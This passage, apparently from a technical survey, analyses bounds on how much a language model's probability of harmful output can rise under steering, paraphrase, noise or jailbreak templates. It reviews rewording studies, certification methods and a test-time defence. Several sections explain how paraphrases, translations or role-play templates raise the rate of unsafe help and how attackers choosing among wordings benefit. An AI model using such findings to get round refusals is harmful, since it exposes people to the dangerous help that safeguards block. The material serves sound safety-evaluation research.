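plus a correction that matters less and less as p falls. Log probability is thus roughly a measure of squared distance. The density of the noise falls with the square of its length, so failures far beyond the nearest one are much less likely still, and most of the rare failures that do occur lie close to the nearest point on the boundary. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ to 4.65σ lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0000016, and log p from −4.6 to −13.3.

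Because of the square, each further tenfold reduction in accidents gives developers less additional protection against someone who pushes in the right direction. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the boundary away by about 1.04σ, but cutting it from 0.00001 to 0.000001 moves it by only 0.49σ.

Some rare events work differently. Suppose a harmful answer requires six particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10%. Then p is one in a million, and an attacker who can force the model's tokens has to force all six. If the answer requires twelve such tokens, p is one in a trillion and the attacker has to force twelve. Here −log p is proportional to the attacker's work, with no square involved, as in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues.

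Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on several image classifiers, at noise levels that produced 1% errors. For most pictures, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicted. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the classifier's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. The rate of one kind of error therefore gave a fair estimate of the distance to that kind, but not to another kind that was about eight times closer.

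*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) builds on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a related result that holds for failures of any shape. If failures have probability Φ(a) under standard normal noise, then the points within a distance η of some failure have probability at least Φ(a + η). With p = 0.000001, at least half of all random draws are within 4.75 of a failure, and exactly half are if the boundary is flat.

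Researchers can generate prompts from Gaussian noise, even though text itself is not Gaussian. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) drew a list of normally distributed numbers, turned it into a prompt using a second language model's vocabulary, and sent the prompt to the model under test. They counted a response as a failure if its length or repetitiveness exceeded a set limit, so the failures wasted compute but were not dangerous.

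In one of their set-ups, 200 numbers determined a prompt of 40 tokens. If one such prompt in ten thousand caused a failure, the inequality would guarantee that at least half of all random draws were within 3.72 of a failing one, whereas two random draws are typically about 20 apart. However, a short move in the space of 200 numbers can replace many of the 40 tokens, so it need not be a light edit of the prompt. The inequality also does not identify the direction of the move, and an attacker who sees only the model's responses has to search 200 dimensions to find it.

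## What a bound on relative change would guarantee

Fitted curves can predict how far p will rise, but only an upper bound can guarantee that it will rise no further. Suppose the log-derivative of p never exceeds L anywhere along a path of length d, such as d units of steering strength. The total rise in log p is then at most Ld, so

p(end) ≤ p(start) · exp(Ld).

With Ld = 5, the factor is 148, so a baseline probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 1.5 in ten thousand.

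An additive guarantee might instead limit any rise in p to 0.01, but that would let a probability of one in a million become about one in a hundred. An attacker who needed a million attempts on average would still need at least 6,700 under the multiplicative guarantee, but might need only 100 under the additive one. The additive guarantee is better for common outputs. At a baseline of 0.1, it keeps p at or below 0.11, while a 148-fold limit allows any probability. The two guarantees permit the same rise at a baseline of about 0.00007. A developer could lower the additive limit to suit rare outputs, but it would have to be about as small as the baseline, which differs from prompt to prompt.

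### One bound for every event of the same rarity

Dupuis and colleagues derived an upper limit on the log-derivative at a given point. They write the event's probability as exp(−M), so M is 13.8 for one in a million. Let W(x) be the score of response x in the chosen direction, meaning the rate at which log P(x) changes. The cumulant generating function of the score is

H(α) = log E[exp(αW)],

where E is the average over all the model's responses and α is any positive number. H is large if some responses have very high scores, because the exponential magnifies them. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the log-derivative S of the event satisfies

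S ≤ min over α > 0 of [H(α) + M] / α.

They use a general formula for divergences between distributions, but there is a shorter proof. S is the average of W over the responses in the event. The exponential function is convex, so exp(αS) is at most the average of exp(αW) over those responses. That average is at most the average over all responses divided by the event's probability, because the responses outside the event can only add to the total. So exp(αS) is at most exp(H(α)) · exp(M). Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives the bound.

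Every α gives a valid bound, and minimising over α picks the tightest. When α is small, M/α is huge. When α is very large, the bound approaches the highest score of any response, which is usually unhelpful. The best α typically lies in between, and it grows as the event gets rarer.

The result covers every event with probability exp(−M) or more, for one prompt, one direction and one setting of the model. It needs no harmful samples or judge because it doesn't use a definition of harm, which makes it suitable for screening. If the bound is small, the direction cannot easily raise the probability of any of these events, harmful or not. A large bound is inconclusive, because the outputs that become more likely may be harmless. For example, a steering vector that makes a model reply in French would have a large bound even if it didn't make harmful replies more likely.

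The simplest worked case shifts the mean of a normally distributed number with variance one. The score is the number's distance above the mean, and H(α) = α²/2. The bound is the minimum of α/2 + M/α, which is √(2M), reached at α = √(2M). Dupuis and colleagues print √(2M + 1), but their own formula for H gives √(2M). For an event with probability one in a million, the bound is 5.26, which is 6% above the exact slope of 4.95 for the event that the number exceeds a threshold.

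### Why the variance of the score is not enough

A more familiar limit, of the Cramér–Rao type, uses only the variance of the score, which is the Fisher information F:

|S| ≤ √F · √((1 − p) / p).

The table compares the two bounds for the normal example, where F = 1.

| Probability of the event | Bound from H, √(2M) | Cramér–Rao type bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 4.29 | 100 |
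| 0.000001 | 5.26 | 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 6.44 | 31,623 |

The Cramér–Rao type bound fails because limiting the variance does not rule out extreme scores on a tiny set of responses. If the responses in a one-in-a-million event all had a score of 1,000, they would contribute 1,000² × 0.000001 = 1 to the variance, the full amount that F = 1 allows. Such scores are practically impossible under a normal distribution, and H reflects this because it depends on the whole distribution of scores, including the tail.

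The difference between the two bounds is just as large over a finite change. Both bounds on the slope of log p get smaller as p rises, so the limit on p comes from integrating each one over the change. If p starts at one in a million and the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the bound from H limits p to 0.00012, while the Cramér–Rao type bound limits it to 0.23. The true value for a threshold event is 0.00009.

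For a real language model, estimating H is a rare-event problem, since at large α most of the average comes from responses that the model hardly ever gives. Dupuis and colleagues give bounds that are easier to compute, because they need only the variance of the score and its highest possible value. These help little with rare outputs. If the variance is 1 and the highest score is 10, one response in 101 could score 10. For any rarer event, the best possible bound from those two numbers is therefore 10, the highest score. For long answers, whose scores add up over many tokens, that maximum could be very high.

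### Two prompts with no path between them

A rewording has no slope, but we can bound its effect by comparing the response distributions under the old and new prompts. If no response is more than exp(K) times as likely under the new prompt as under the old, then p cannot grow by more than a factor of exp(K), because p is a sum of response probabilities. K is the worst-case log ratio, and it replaces Ld in the bound.

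Limiting the average log ratio gives much weaker protection than limiting the worst case. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log ratio over the responses to the new prompt. With a worst-case limit of 5 nats, a probability of one in a million can rise to 0.00015. With a KL limit of 5 nats, it can rise to 0.41, because a large rise in one set of responses is averaged with small changes in the others. At 13.8 nats, the negative natural logarithm of the baseline probability, both limits allow the probability to reach 1. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proves that this threshold is the same for a family of divergences between the average and the worst case.

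All these bounds cover every possible response, which makes them hard for a useful model to satisfy. A request for a bread recipe and a request for a nerve agent can differ by one word. A good model will often give the bread recipe under the first prompt and almost never under the second, so the worst-case log ratio between the two prompts is very large. But the model's probability of describing a nerve agent may be tiny under both. A developer only needs to bound the ratio for harmful responses, but a proof that does not use the definition of harm has to bound it for the bread recipe too.

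### A ceiling on each forbidden answer

One way round this is to compare the model's answers with a fixed reference that never sees the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots that should stay on one topic. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about that topic. The main model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x. The system releases the answer only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the guide's probability for the same text without the prompt. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. The probability of releasing y is therefore at most

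2^(kN) · T · G(y)

for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker can make L favour a forbidden answer, but cannot change G(y) for that answer.

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The forbidden answers came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical categories removed. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers, 95% of the forbidden answers had a ceiling below 10⁻¹⁰. To bring the ceiling below 10⁻⁵ for every forbidden answer in the test set, the system had to reject 15% of medical answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% with a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰.

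The ceiling applies to one exact wording, whereas p is the total probability of all harmful wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over all forbidden answers is intractable. They suggest a ceiling of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second, if one forbidden answer a year is acceptable. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so a single forbidden answer at the ceiling would appear about 0.3 times a year on average. If a thousand different forbidden answers were each at the ceiling, the service could produce about 315 a year.

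It is also hard to derive a bound on the whole set of forbidden answers from the guide. At the setting that best separated medical from other answers, k was 5.35, so the factor for a 100-token answer is 2⁵³⁵, or about 10¹⁶¹. The bound is therefore below 1 only if the guide's total probability of producing any forbidden answer of that length is below about 10⁻¹⁶¹.

The guide also checks for topic rather than safety. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot whose guide accepts "Once a year" as an answer about tax returns, and so might accept the same answer when someone asks how often to shower. A medical guide could likewise accept dangerous medical advice.

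### A safe model as the reference

Copyright researchers have developed a bound that covers whole sets of responses. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its response distribution is within k bits of the distribution of a safe model trained without the work. In the worst-case version, the probability of any set of responses is at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. The version based on KL divergence needs an extra assumption and adds a constant δ to the bound.

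They build such a model by splitting the training data so that each work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. For every response they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the two models' distributions have a total variation distance of 0.5 (half of the probability would have to move to turn one into the other), k is at most one bit, so copying is at most twice as likely as under the safe model. The drawbacks are that each model is trained on only half the data and that the rescaling may be impractical for long texts. An alternative method samples from an ordinary model and rejects any response whose probability is too many times higher than under the safe models. If it rejects half of the samples, each answer takes two samples on average and the guarantee loosens by one bit.

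This guarantee limits the effect of changing the model while the prompt stays fixed, but not the effect of changing the prompt. Vyas and colleagues note that if a user pastes in a protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will comply too, so the definition allows the copying. To use the idea against harmful answers, a developer would need a reference model that gives almost no harmful help under any prompt, perhaps because its training data lacked the dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak that worked on the reference model would escape the guarantee. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition guarantees nothing against many prompts used together. Similarly, someone could assemble a dangerous answer from several harmless-looking ones.

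*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies near access-freeness token by token. At each step, the method blends the next-token probabilities of a capable model and a safe one, staying within a budget of KL divergence from the safe model. With a 70-billion-parameter capable model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe one, this took about 1.1 times the usual computation. Across six pairs of models, it removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the capable model and the safe one.

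The per-token budgets add up over the response, however, and Vijayavallabh found that at the recommended setting the total is too large to exclude anything. At 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, while the negative log probability of a typical protected 50-token passage under the safe model was only 159.8 nats. The method still worked in practice at budgets well beyond the point where the guarantee for such a passage became empty, so an empty guarantee does not mean that a defence fails. The guarantee would become empty far sooner for harmful answers, because a harmful answer can take many forms and so can have a much higher total probability than one exact passage. A baseline probability of one in a million corresponds to only 13.8 nats. At 3 nats per token, the budget would exceed that by the fifth token, and even at 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee would hold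 for only 27 tokens.

In Vijayavallabh's alternative, the bound does not grow with the length of the response. The system draws n complete responses from the safe model and uses any rule to choose which one to release. No response can become more than n times as likely, because the system can only release something the safe model wrote. With n = 64, a response with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 64 in a million, even if the rule is malicious. The system must generate 64 responses for every answer, and no answer can be better than the best one the safe model writes.

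### Noise added to the input

Differential privacy comes closest to a multiplicative guarantee against changes to the input. It was invented to hide individual records in a database by adding randomness to whatever is computed from them. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They add random noise inside an image classifier, scaled to the largest change they want to withstand. For any change up to that size, the average score of every label then satisfies

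score before ≤ exp(ε) · score after + δ,

and the same holds with before and after exchanged. The classifier has to process each image many times with fresh noise to estimate the averages, and more noise means less accurate predictions.

The constant δ only slightly weakens a guarantee that the top label stays in first place. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a label that scores 0.7 is certain to stay ahead of one that scores 0.2. But the same bound allows a score of one in a million to rise to about 0.01, almost entirely because of δ. To limit the relative increase of rare outputs, δ must be zero or far below their baseline scores.

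When δ is zero, the guarantee extends to larger changes in the same way as the growth bound. Under metric differential privacy, as described in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026), the probability of any output can differ between two inputs by a factor of at most exp(ε · distance), so ε takes the place of L. The inputs can be discrete, and the distance can be the number of changed words. If a system randomised a prompt in this way before passing it to a language model, the guarantee would also apply to the model's responses and to the judge's verdicts on them, since later processing cannot weaken it.

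This takes a lot of noise. If a system replaces each token, with probability one half, by a random one from a vocabulary of 100,000, about half the prompt becomes nonsense, yet ε is still 11.5 nats per changed token. After two changed tokens, the guarantee no longer limits the probability of an output with a baseline of one in a million. To bring ε down to 1, the system could let the original token through only about three times in 100,000. Choosing replacements with similar meanings should preserve more of the prompt. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (2025), a survey, describes how such methods adapt the noise to the similarity between data points. The guarantee is then strong only when the changed word is close in meaning to the original.

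Published certificates against jailbreaks mostly bound quantities other than the relative change in p. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a filter's classification of a prompt will not change under up to a certain number of token edits, which does not limit p for a prompt that the filter wrongly passes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses a defence that randomly alters the characters of a prompt. It assumes that once at least k characters of an adversarial suffix have changed, the jailbreak works with probability at most ε. This limit is absolute, so an ε of 0.01 would allow a ten-thousandfold rise from one in a million. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute bounds on p itself for one prompt at a time, including lower bounds for very small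 values. Their method can certify a baseline, but not how far p would rise under another wording.

### An L too large to help

The growth bound holds only if L bounds the log-derivative at every point on the path, and measuring slopes at a finite number of points cannot establish this. Suppose a tester finds a log-derivative of 2 at eleven evenly spaced steering strengths between 0 and 1. From these measurements, the tester would expect p to rise about sevenfold. But if p starts at one in a million and log p rises by an extra 10 nats in a narrow gap between two of those strengths, p reaches about 0.16.

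A proof can cover the gaps by putting a limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast each layer's output changes with its input. The bounds for successive layers multiply. Standard self-attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another, has no such bound over all inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that self-attention does have a bound if the inputs are bounded in size, but that this bound grows with the square root of the text's length. Making the text 100 times longer therefore makes the bound ten times larger for each attention layer, and 10³⁰ times larger for thirty layers together.

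In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with limits on their weights to control their Lipschitz bound. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With L that large, the growth bound would allow an output's probability to rise from one in a million to certainty after a change of about 10⁻²⁶³.

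A tight bound on a model's logits becomes loose for a whole response. If a change of one unit moves every logit by at most 0.1, the log probability of each token can change by up to 0.2, and that of a 100-token answer by up to 20. After a change of 0.7 units, the bound would no longer rule out a one-in-a-million answer becoming certain.

The true sensitivity may be far lower than these figures. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. But computing the smallest valid bound for a network is computationally hard, so a developer who wants a proof must usually use a looser one.

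## How far rewording a request moves the probability

Provable bounds allow far larger rises in p than seem likely in practice, so researchers have to measure how far p moves. Angell and colleagues did this for ordinary rewording. They asked xAI's language model Grok-3 for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request and told it that the purpose was safety testing. They chose it because it refused such tasks less often than comparable models, but it still declined four requests related to biosecurity. That left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The rewrites resemble the ways different users might ask the same question, and nobody optimised them to get past a refusal.

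Angell and colleagues estimated p for the original requests and their rewrites by importance sampling. Some rewrites shifted p by several orders of magnitude, and a test with one greedy response or a few samples would have missed many of these shifts. They report results on three models for two randomly chosen requests, one about demeaning a person because of their gender and the other about spreading xenophobia. The table compares p for the original wording with the highest p among the 25 rewrites.

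| Request and model | Original p | Highest rewrite | Ratio | Log ratio (nats) | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 300 million | 19.5 | 0.0015 |
| Gender, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0014 |
| Gender, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 | undefined | undefined | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia, Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 204,000 | 12.2 | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2.2 million | 14.6 | 0.28 |
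| Xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 2,250 | 7.7 | 0.45 |

Phi-4 on the gender request is the most fragile case in the table by log ratio, and Qwen on the xenophobia request is the least fragile of those with a defined ratio. Yet after the rewording, Qwen gives a harmful answer 45% of the time, 300 times as often as Phi-4. The rewording cuts the expected number of attempts an attacker needs from 200 billion to about 670 on Phi-4, and from 5,000 to about two on Qwen. It saves far more attempts on Phi-4, but an attacker who had both rewrites and was choosing a target would care about the attempts still needed, and Qwen is much weaker by that standard.

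The baselines are so small that the absolute rise practically equals the final probability in every row. The log ratio depends on both the baseline and the final probability, but in this table mostly on the baseline. Across the five rows with a defined ratio, the baseline probabilities span 17.5 nats, while the probabilities under the highest rewrites span only 5.8. Ranking these five cases by log ratio gives almost the same order as ranking them by how rare the harmful output was initially.

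### How much of the ratio is real

Only one of the six baselines, Qwen's 0.0002, is high enough to detect with 10,000 plain samples, which would include two harmful responses on average. The other five are below one in a million, and importance sampling can badly underestimate a probability that low without any sign of the error in the data. The largest ratios in the table are therefore calculated from the baselines that are hardest to check.

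A small change in method can reorder the cases. With the floor of 0.000001 that Angell and colleagues used in their comparison with plain sampling, the ratio for Phi-4 on the gender request drops from 300 million to 1,500, below Qwen's 2,250 on the xenophobia request. The undefined ratio becomes 140,000. A more cautious tester might assume only that p is below about 0.0003, which is all that 10,000 harmless responses can establish. The tester could then conclude only that the Phi-4 rewrite is at least five times as likely to produce harm as the original. Under all of these assumptions, the absolute rise in Phi-4's probability of harm stays between 0.0012 and 0.0015.

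The rewrite column reports the highest of 25 rewrites, which would usually exceed the original even if rewording made no difference on average. Suppose the log probabilities of the rewrites scatter around that of the original with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The highest of 25 will typically be about 5.9 nats above the original, a rise of more than 300-fold, although each rewrite is as likely to lower p as to raise it. Noise in the estimates raises the maximum further, because a rewrite with an overestimated p is more likely to be the highest.

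Selecting the highest of 25 probabilities can explain only part of the increase, because their average is at least a 25th of the highest one. For Qwen on the xenophobia request, the average over the rewrites is therefore at least 0.018, or 90 times the original p, even if the other 24 rewrites never produce a harmful answer. An attacker who picked one of the 25 at random for each attempt would need at most 56 attempts on average, compared with 5,000 for the original. The median rewrite could still be no more likely than the original to produce a harmful answer.

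Angell and colleagues also checked the rewrites by sampling new responses directly from the models. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to its worst rewrite (the one with the highest estimate). The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response. The last column repeats results from the earlier test with 10,000 samples, which covered all 313 requests.

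| Model | Original, 100 samples | Worst rewrite, 100 samples | Original, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% | 63.9% |

The responses were new, so chance errors in the importance sampling cannot explain the rise from the first column to the second. Another check used 200 plain samples per prompt. For the worst rewrites, excluding those with an estimate of zero, its results agreed with the importance sampling estimates.

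In the last two columns, 100 samples of the worst rewrite exposed about as many requests as 10,000 samples of the original. When p is small, the chance of at least one harmful response depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of samples, so we would expect this match if the worst rewrite typically had a p about a hundred times that of the original, a rise of 4.6 nats. This figure is rough because results for 100 requests have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points. It also describes the requests as a group, and individual requests may have moved much more or much less. I would still trust it far more than the 300-million-fold rise, because it comes from plain sampling alone and does not depend on any of the tiny baselines.

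An outsider would not know in advance which rewrite was the worst, but could sample all 25 a hundred times each. This would take 2,500 responses, a quarter as many as sampling the original request 10,000 times, and should expose at least as many requests as the second column shows.

Some of the rise may come from rewrites that change the request. Angell and colleagues found the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning, but some of their printed examples differ from the originals. One original is a request for ways to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, and its rewrite keeps the confrontation but omits the beating. A model has less reason to refuse the milder version. In their notation, the judge also grades each response against the prompt that produced it, so the response to a milder request may be judged by a milder standard of harm.

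The judge's instructions are another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's prompt moved the measured harmful rate of the model DeepSeek V3 between 13.3% and 37.5%, a factor of about 2.8, or one nat. A hundredfold rise is much larger, at about 4.6 nats, and Angell and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout. For very rare outputs, the judge's wording could matter more in relative terms, because a larger share of the harmful verdicts may be mistakes.

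### Rewording can also make a model safer

The results for the worst rewrites don't show what a typical rewording does. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured changes in both directions. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all run at temperature 0.

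Rewording barely changed the average rate of unsafe help. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, 6 showed a statistically significant change, and all but one of those were decreases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% in English to 13.5% in Chinese. Even so, between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

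The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how both findings can be true. The model gave unsafe help with 14.9% of the original requests and with a smaller share in every other form, from 6.5% to 14.3%. But the requests that got unsafe help differed from form to form, so 27.8% got it in at least one. Rewording therefore made the model safer on average, but an attacker who can try several wordings of each request could nearly double the share that gets unsafe help.

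Zhou and colleagues also repeated the original requests five times on two of the models. No answer changed between safe and unsafe, so randomness in the models' answers is unlikely to explain these results. They also had the judge check whether each rewording kept the original intent. Over 90% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures did, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Leaving out the rewordings that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

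These are absolute rates of failure across requests, and they cannot be converted into a change in p for any one request. At temperature 0, an answer can flip because of a tiny shift between two almost equally likely openings or because of a rise of many nats. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, has the same limitation. In that study, 25.4% of the sets of five paraphrases drew both safe and unsafe responses.

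Individual words may cause many of the flips. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models on harmless requests that they had wrongly refused. Replacing one alarming word with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a neutral word changed it by at most 2. If harmful requests behave similarly, a paraphrase that happens to drop an alarming word could raise p sharply. A few of 25 rewrites would then raise p much more than the rest, which would fit both a large maximum and a modest average effect. Nobody has tested this explanation on Angell and colleagues' rewrites.

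### Log ratios for harmless answers

Researchers outside safety already use log ratios to measure sensitivity to wording. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) take a set of prompts with the same intent and the model's response to each. For every pair of prompts, they compute how much the log probability of one prompt's response changes when the model is given the other prompt instead. They ignore the sign, divide by the number of tokens in the response and average over all pairs. They chose ratios so that the overall scale of the probabilities wouldn't affect comparisons between models and prompts.

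The probability of one exact response can change enormously even when the model's behaviour does not. Paraphrasing open-ended instructions changed Llama-2-7b-chat's log-probability by an average of 0.66 nats per token. For a 100-token response, that adds up to 66 nats, yet the model may give the same answer in different words. The total probability of harmful outputs avoids this problem because it includes every harmful wording. The measurement must also record whether that probability rises or falls, since a change that makes harmful answers rarer is not a weakness.

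The physics study *Confidence Without Cause*, from November 2026, is a cleaner case because each problem has one correct answer and a computer algebra system proved that the altered detail cannot affect it. The study used 140 problem families, each with four versions of one problem. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log probability of the correct answer dropped by at least 0.5 nats in half of the families, compared with 22.9% of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's average drop was 1.4 nats and its largest was 13.8, which made the correct answer about a million times less likely.

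In one problem about kinetic energy, increasing the laboratory's floor area from 10 to 80 square metres lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.03 nats, although Qwen still answered correctly every time. The log ratio can therefore detect sensitivity that an accuracy score would miss. The measure takes the largest drop in each family, so it is also a selected maximum, but over three comparisons instead of 25. It has no sampling noise, because the researchers computed the probability of the known answer directly.

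### Predicting the change from a gradient

A rewording is a discrete change to the text, but inside the model it becomes a change in continuous numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used this to approximate the effect of rewording with a derivative. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's hidden states, meaning its activations at some layer, for two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be a possible next token. Their first-order approximation is

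log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The right-hand side is the log-derivative for one token, taken in the direction of the change and multiplied by its size. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so they obtain the bound

|change in log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The prompts combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and y was normally the correct answer. They also used 500 open-ended instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. They conclude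 that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them together, which makes it hard to keep the outputs the same.

The rising bound is weaker evidence than it looks. The actual change in log P is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so if the bound held at every layer, the smallest value would limit the change and the growth in later layers would be irrelevant. The bound also ignores direction. In 3,000 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the product of their lengths is typically about 50 times the size of their dot product.

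The bound applies only to the linear approximation, so the actual change can exceed it. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −10, so that p is 0.000045, and a rewording raises them by 20. Log p rises by 10 nats, but extending its initial slope of almost one predicts a rise of 20. The log probability of a refusal falls by 10 nats, but its initial slope is only 0.000045 in size, so the supposed upper bound on its change is 0.0009 nats, about 11,000 times too small.

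Liu and Chu did not compare the predicted changes with the actual ones, and they acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. One of their results suggests that the bound is a poor guide for unlikely outputs. When y was a random digit instead of an answer option, the bound was higher but the actual change in log probability was much smaller. They attribute the small change to the low probability of such tokens, but a low probability limits only the absolute change in probability, not the change in log probability.

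Liu and Chu found better evidence that the distance between hidden states matters. On science questions, the log probability that Qwen1.5-4B gave to the correct answer differed by 2.49 nats on average between equivalent prompts, a factor of 12. They then replaced the hidden state for one prompt with that for the other. This reduced the difference to 1.66 nats when done a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. The result shows that the gap in hidden states causes some of the sensitivity, but not that the gradient can predict how much. Within each family of models, the bound also correlated with an existing sensitivity score based on how often answers switch between right and wrong, but each family contained only two or three models.

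Zhang and Wang (2026) compared predictions from the same first-order formula with actual changes in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They altered a token or swapped a name in a prompt, transferred the resulting activation of one internal component at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of the correct next token. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 20% and 53%.

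Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes, helped in some tasks. When Zhang and Wang also divided the change into five steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20% to 4% on a name-swapping task, but only from 53% to 49% on a task about facts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports much smaller errors for replacing a model's whole state at once, with medians between 0.05% and 3.8% per model. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a curve that flattens large values.

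The approximation can therefore be accurate, but nobody has shown that it is for reworded harmful requests. Rewording such a request changes many tokens at once and may change log p enough for a moderate error to matter. If log p rises by 10 nats, a 20% error in the predicted rise puts the predicted p off by a factor of about 7, and a 50% error by a factor of about 150.

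## Why a small slope can coexist with an easy jailbreak

A derivative describes what happens when a prompt changes slightly, but an attacker can change it completely. Suppose a request has p = 0.000001, and the best small edit raises log p by only 0.05 nats. Ten edits of that size would bring p to about 0.0000016. A role-play template that anyone can copy might bring the same request to p = 0.8, raising log p by 13.6 nats. The slope at the plain request gives no indication that the template exists.

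### Flat regions around a refusal

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) describe a flat neighbourhood of this kind in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, although their study is about a defence. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias add small random noise to the embeddings in eight copies of the prompt and score the response to each copy with OpenAI's moderation classifier. They use the scores to estimate the direction in which harmfulness falls fastest, then move the embeddings a step in that direction.

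They tried this on five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 400 plain harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier flagged the responses to 218 of the jailbreak prompts without the defence and to none with it, after an average of one step. Three other models also ended with no flagged responses. On Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, the number of jailbreak prompts with flagged responses fell from 278 to 59.

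Saglam and Kalogerias mention that the reverse procedure, moving the embeddings towards greater harm, failed to produce meaningfully harmful responses in earlier experiments. They suggest that safety training creates a broad region in which most small changes still lead to a refusal, and that known jailbreaks work in narrow regions too far away for small random changes to reach. They report the failure as a remark in their discussion, without figures or a count of prompts, so it is much weaker evidence than their main results.

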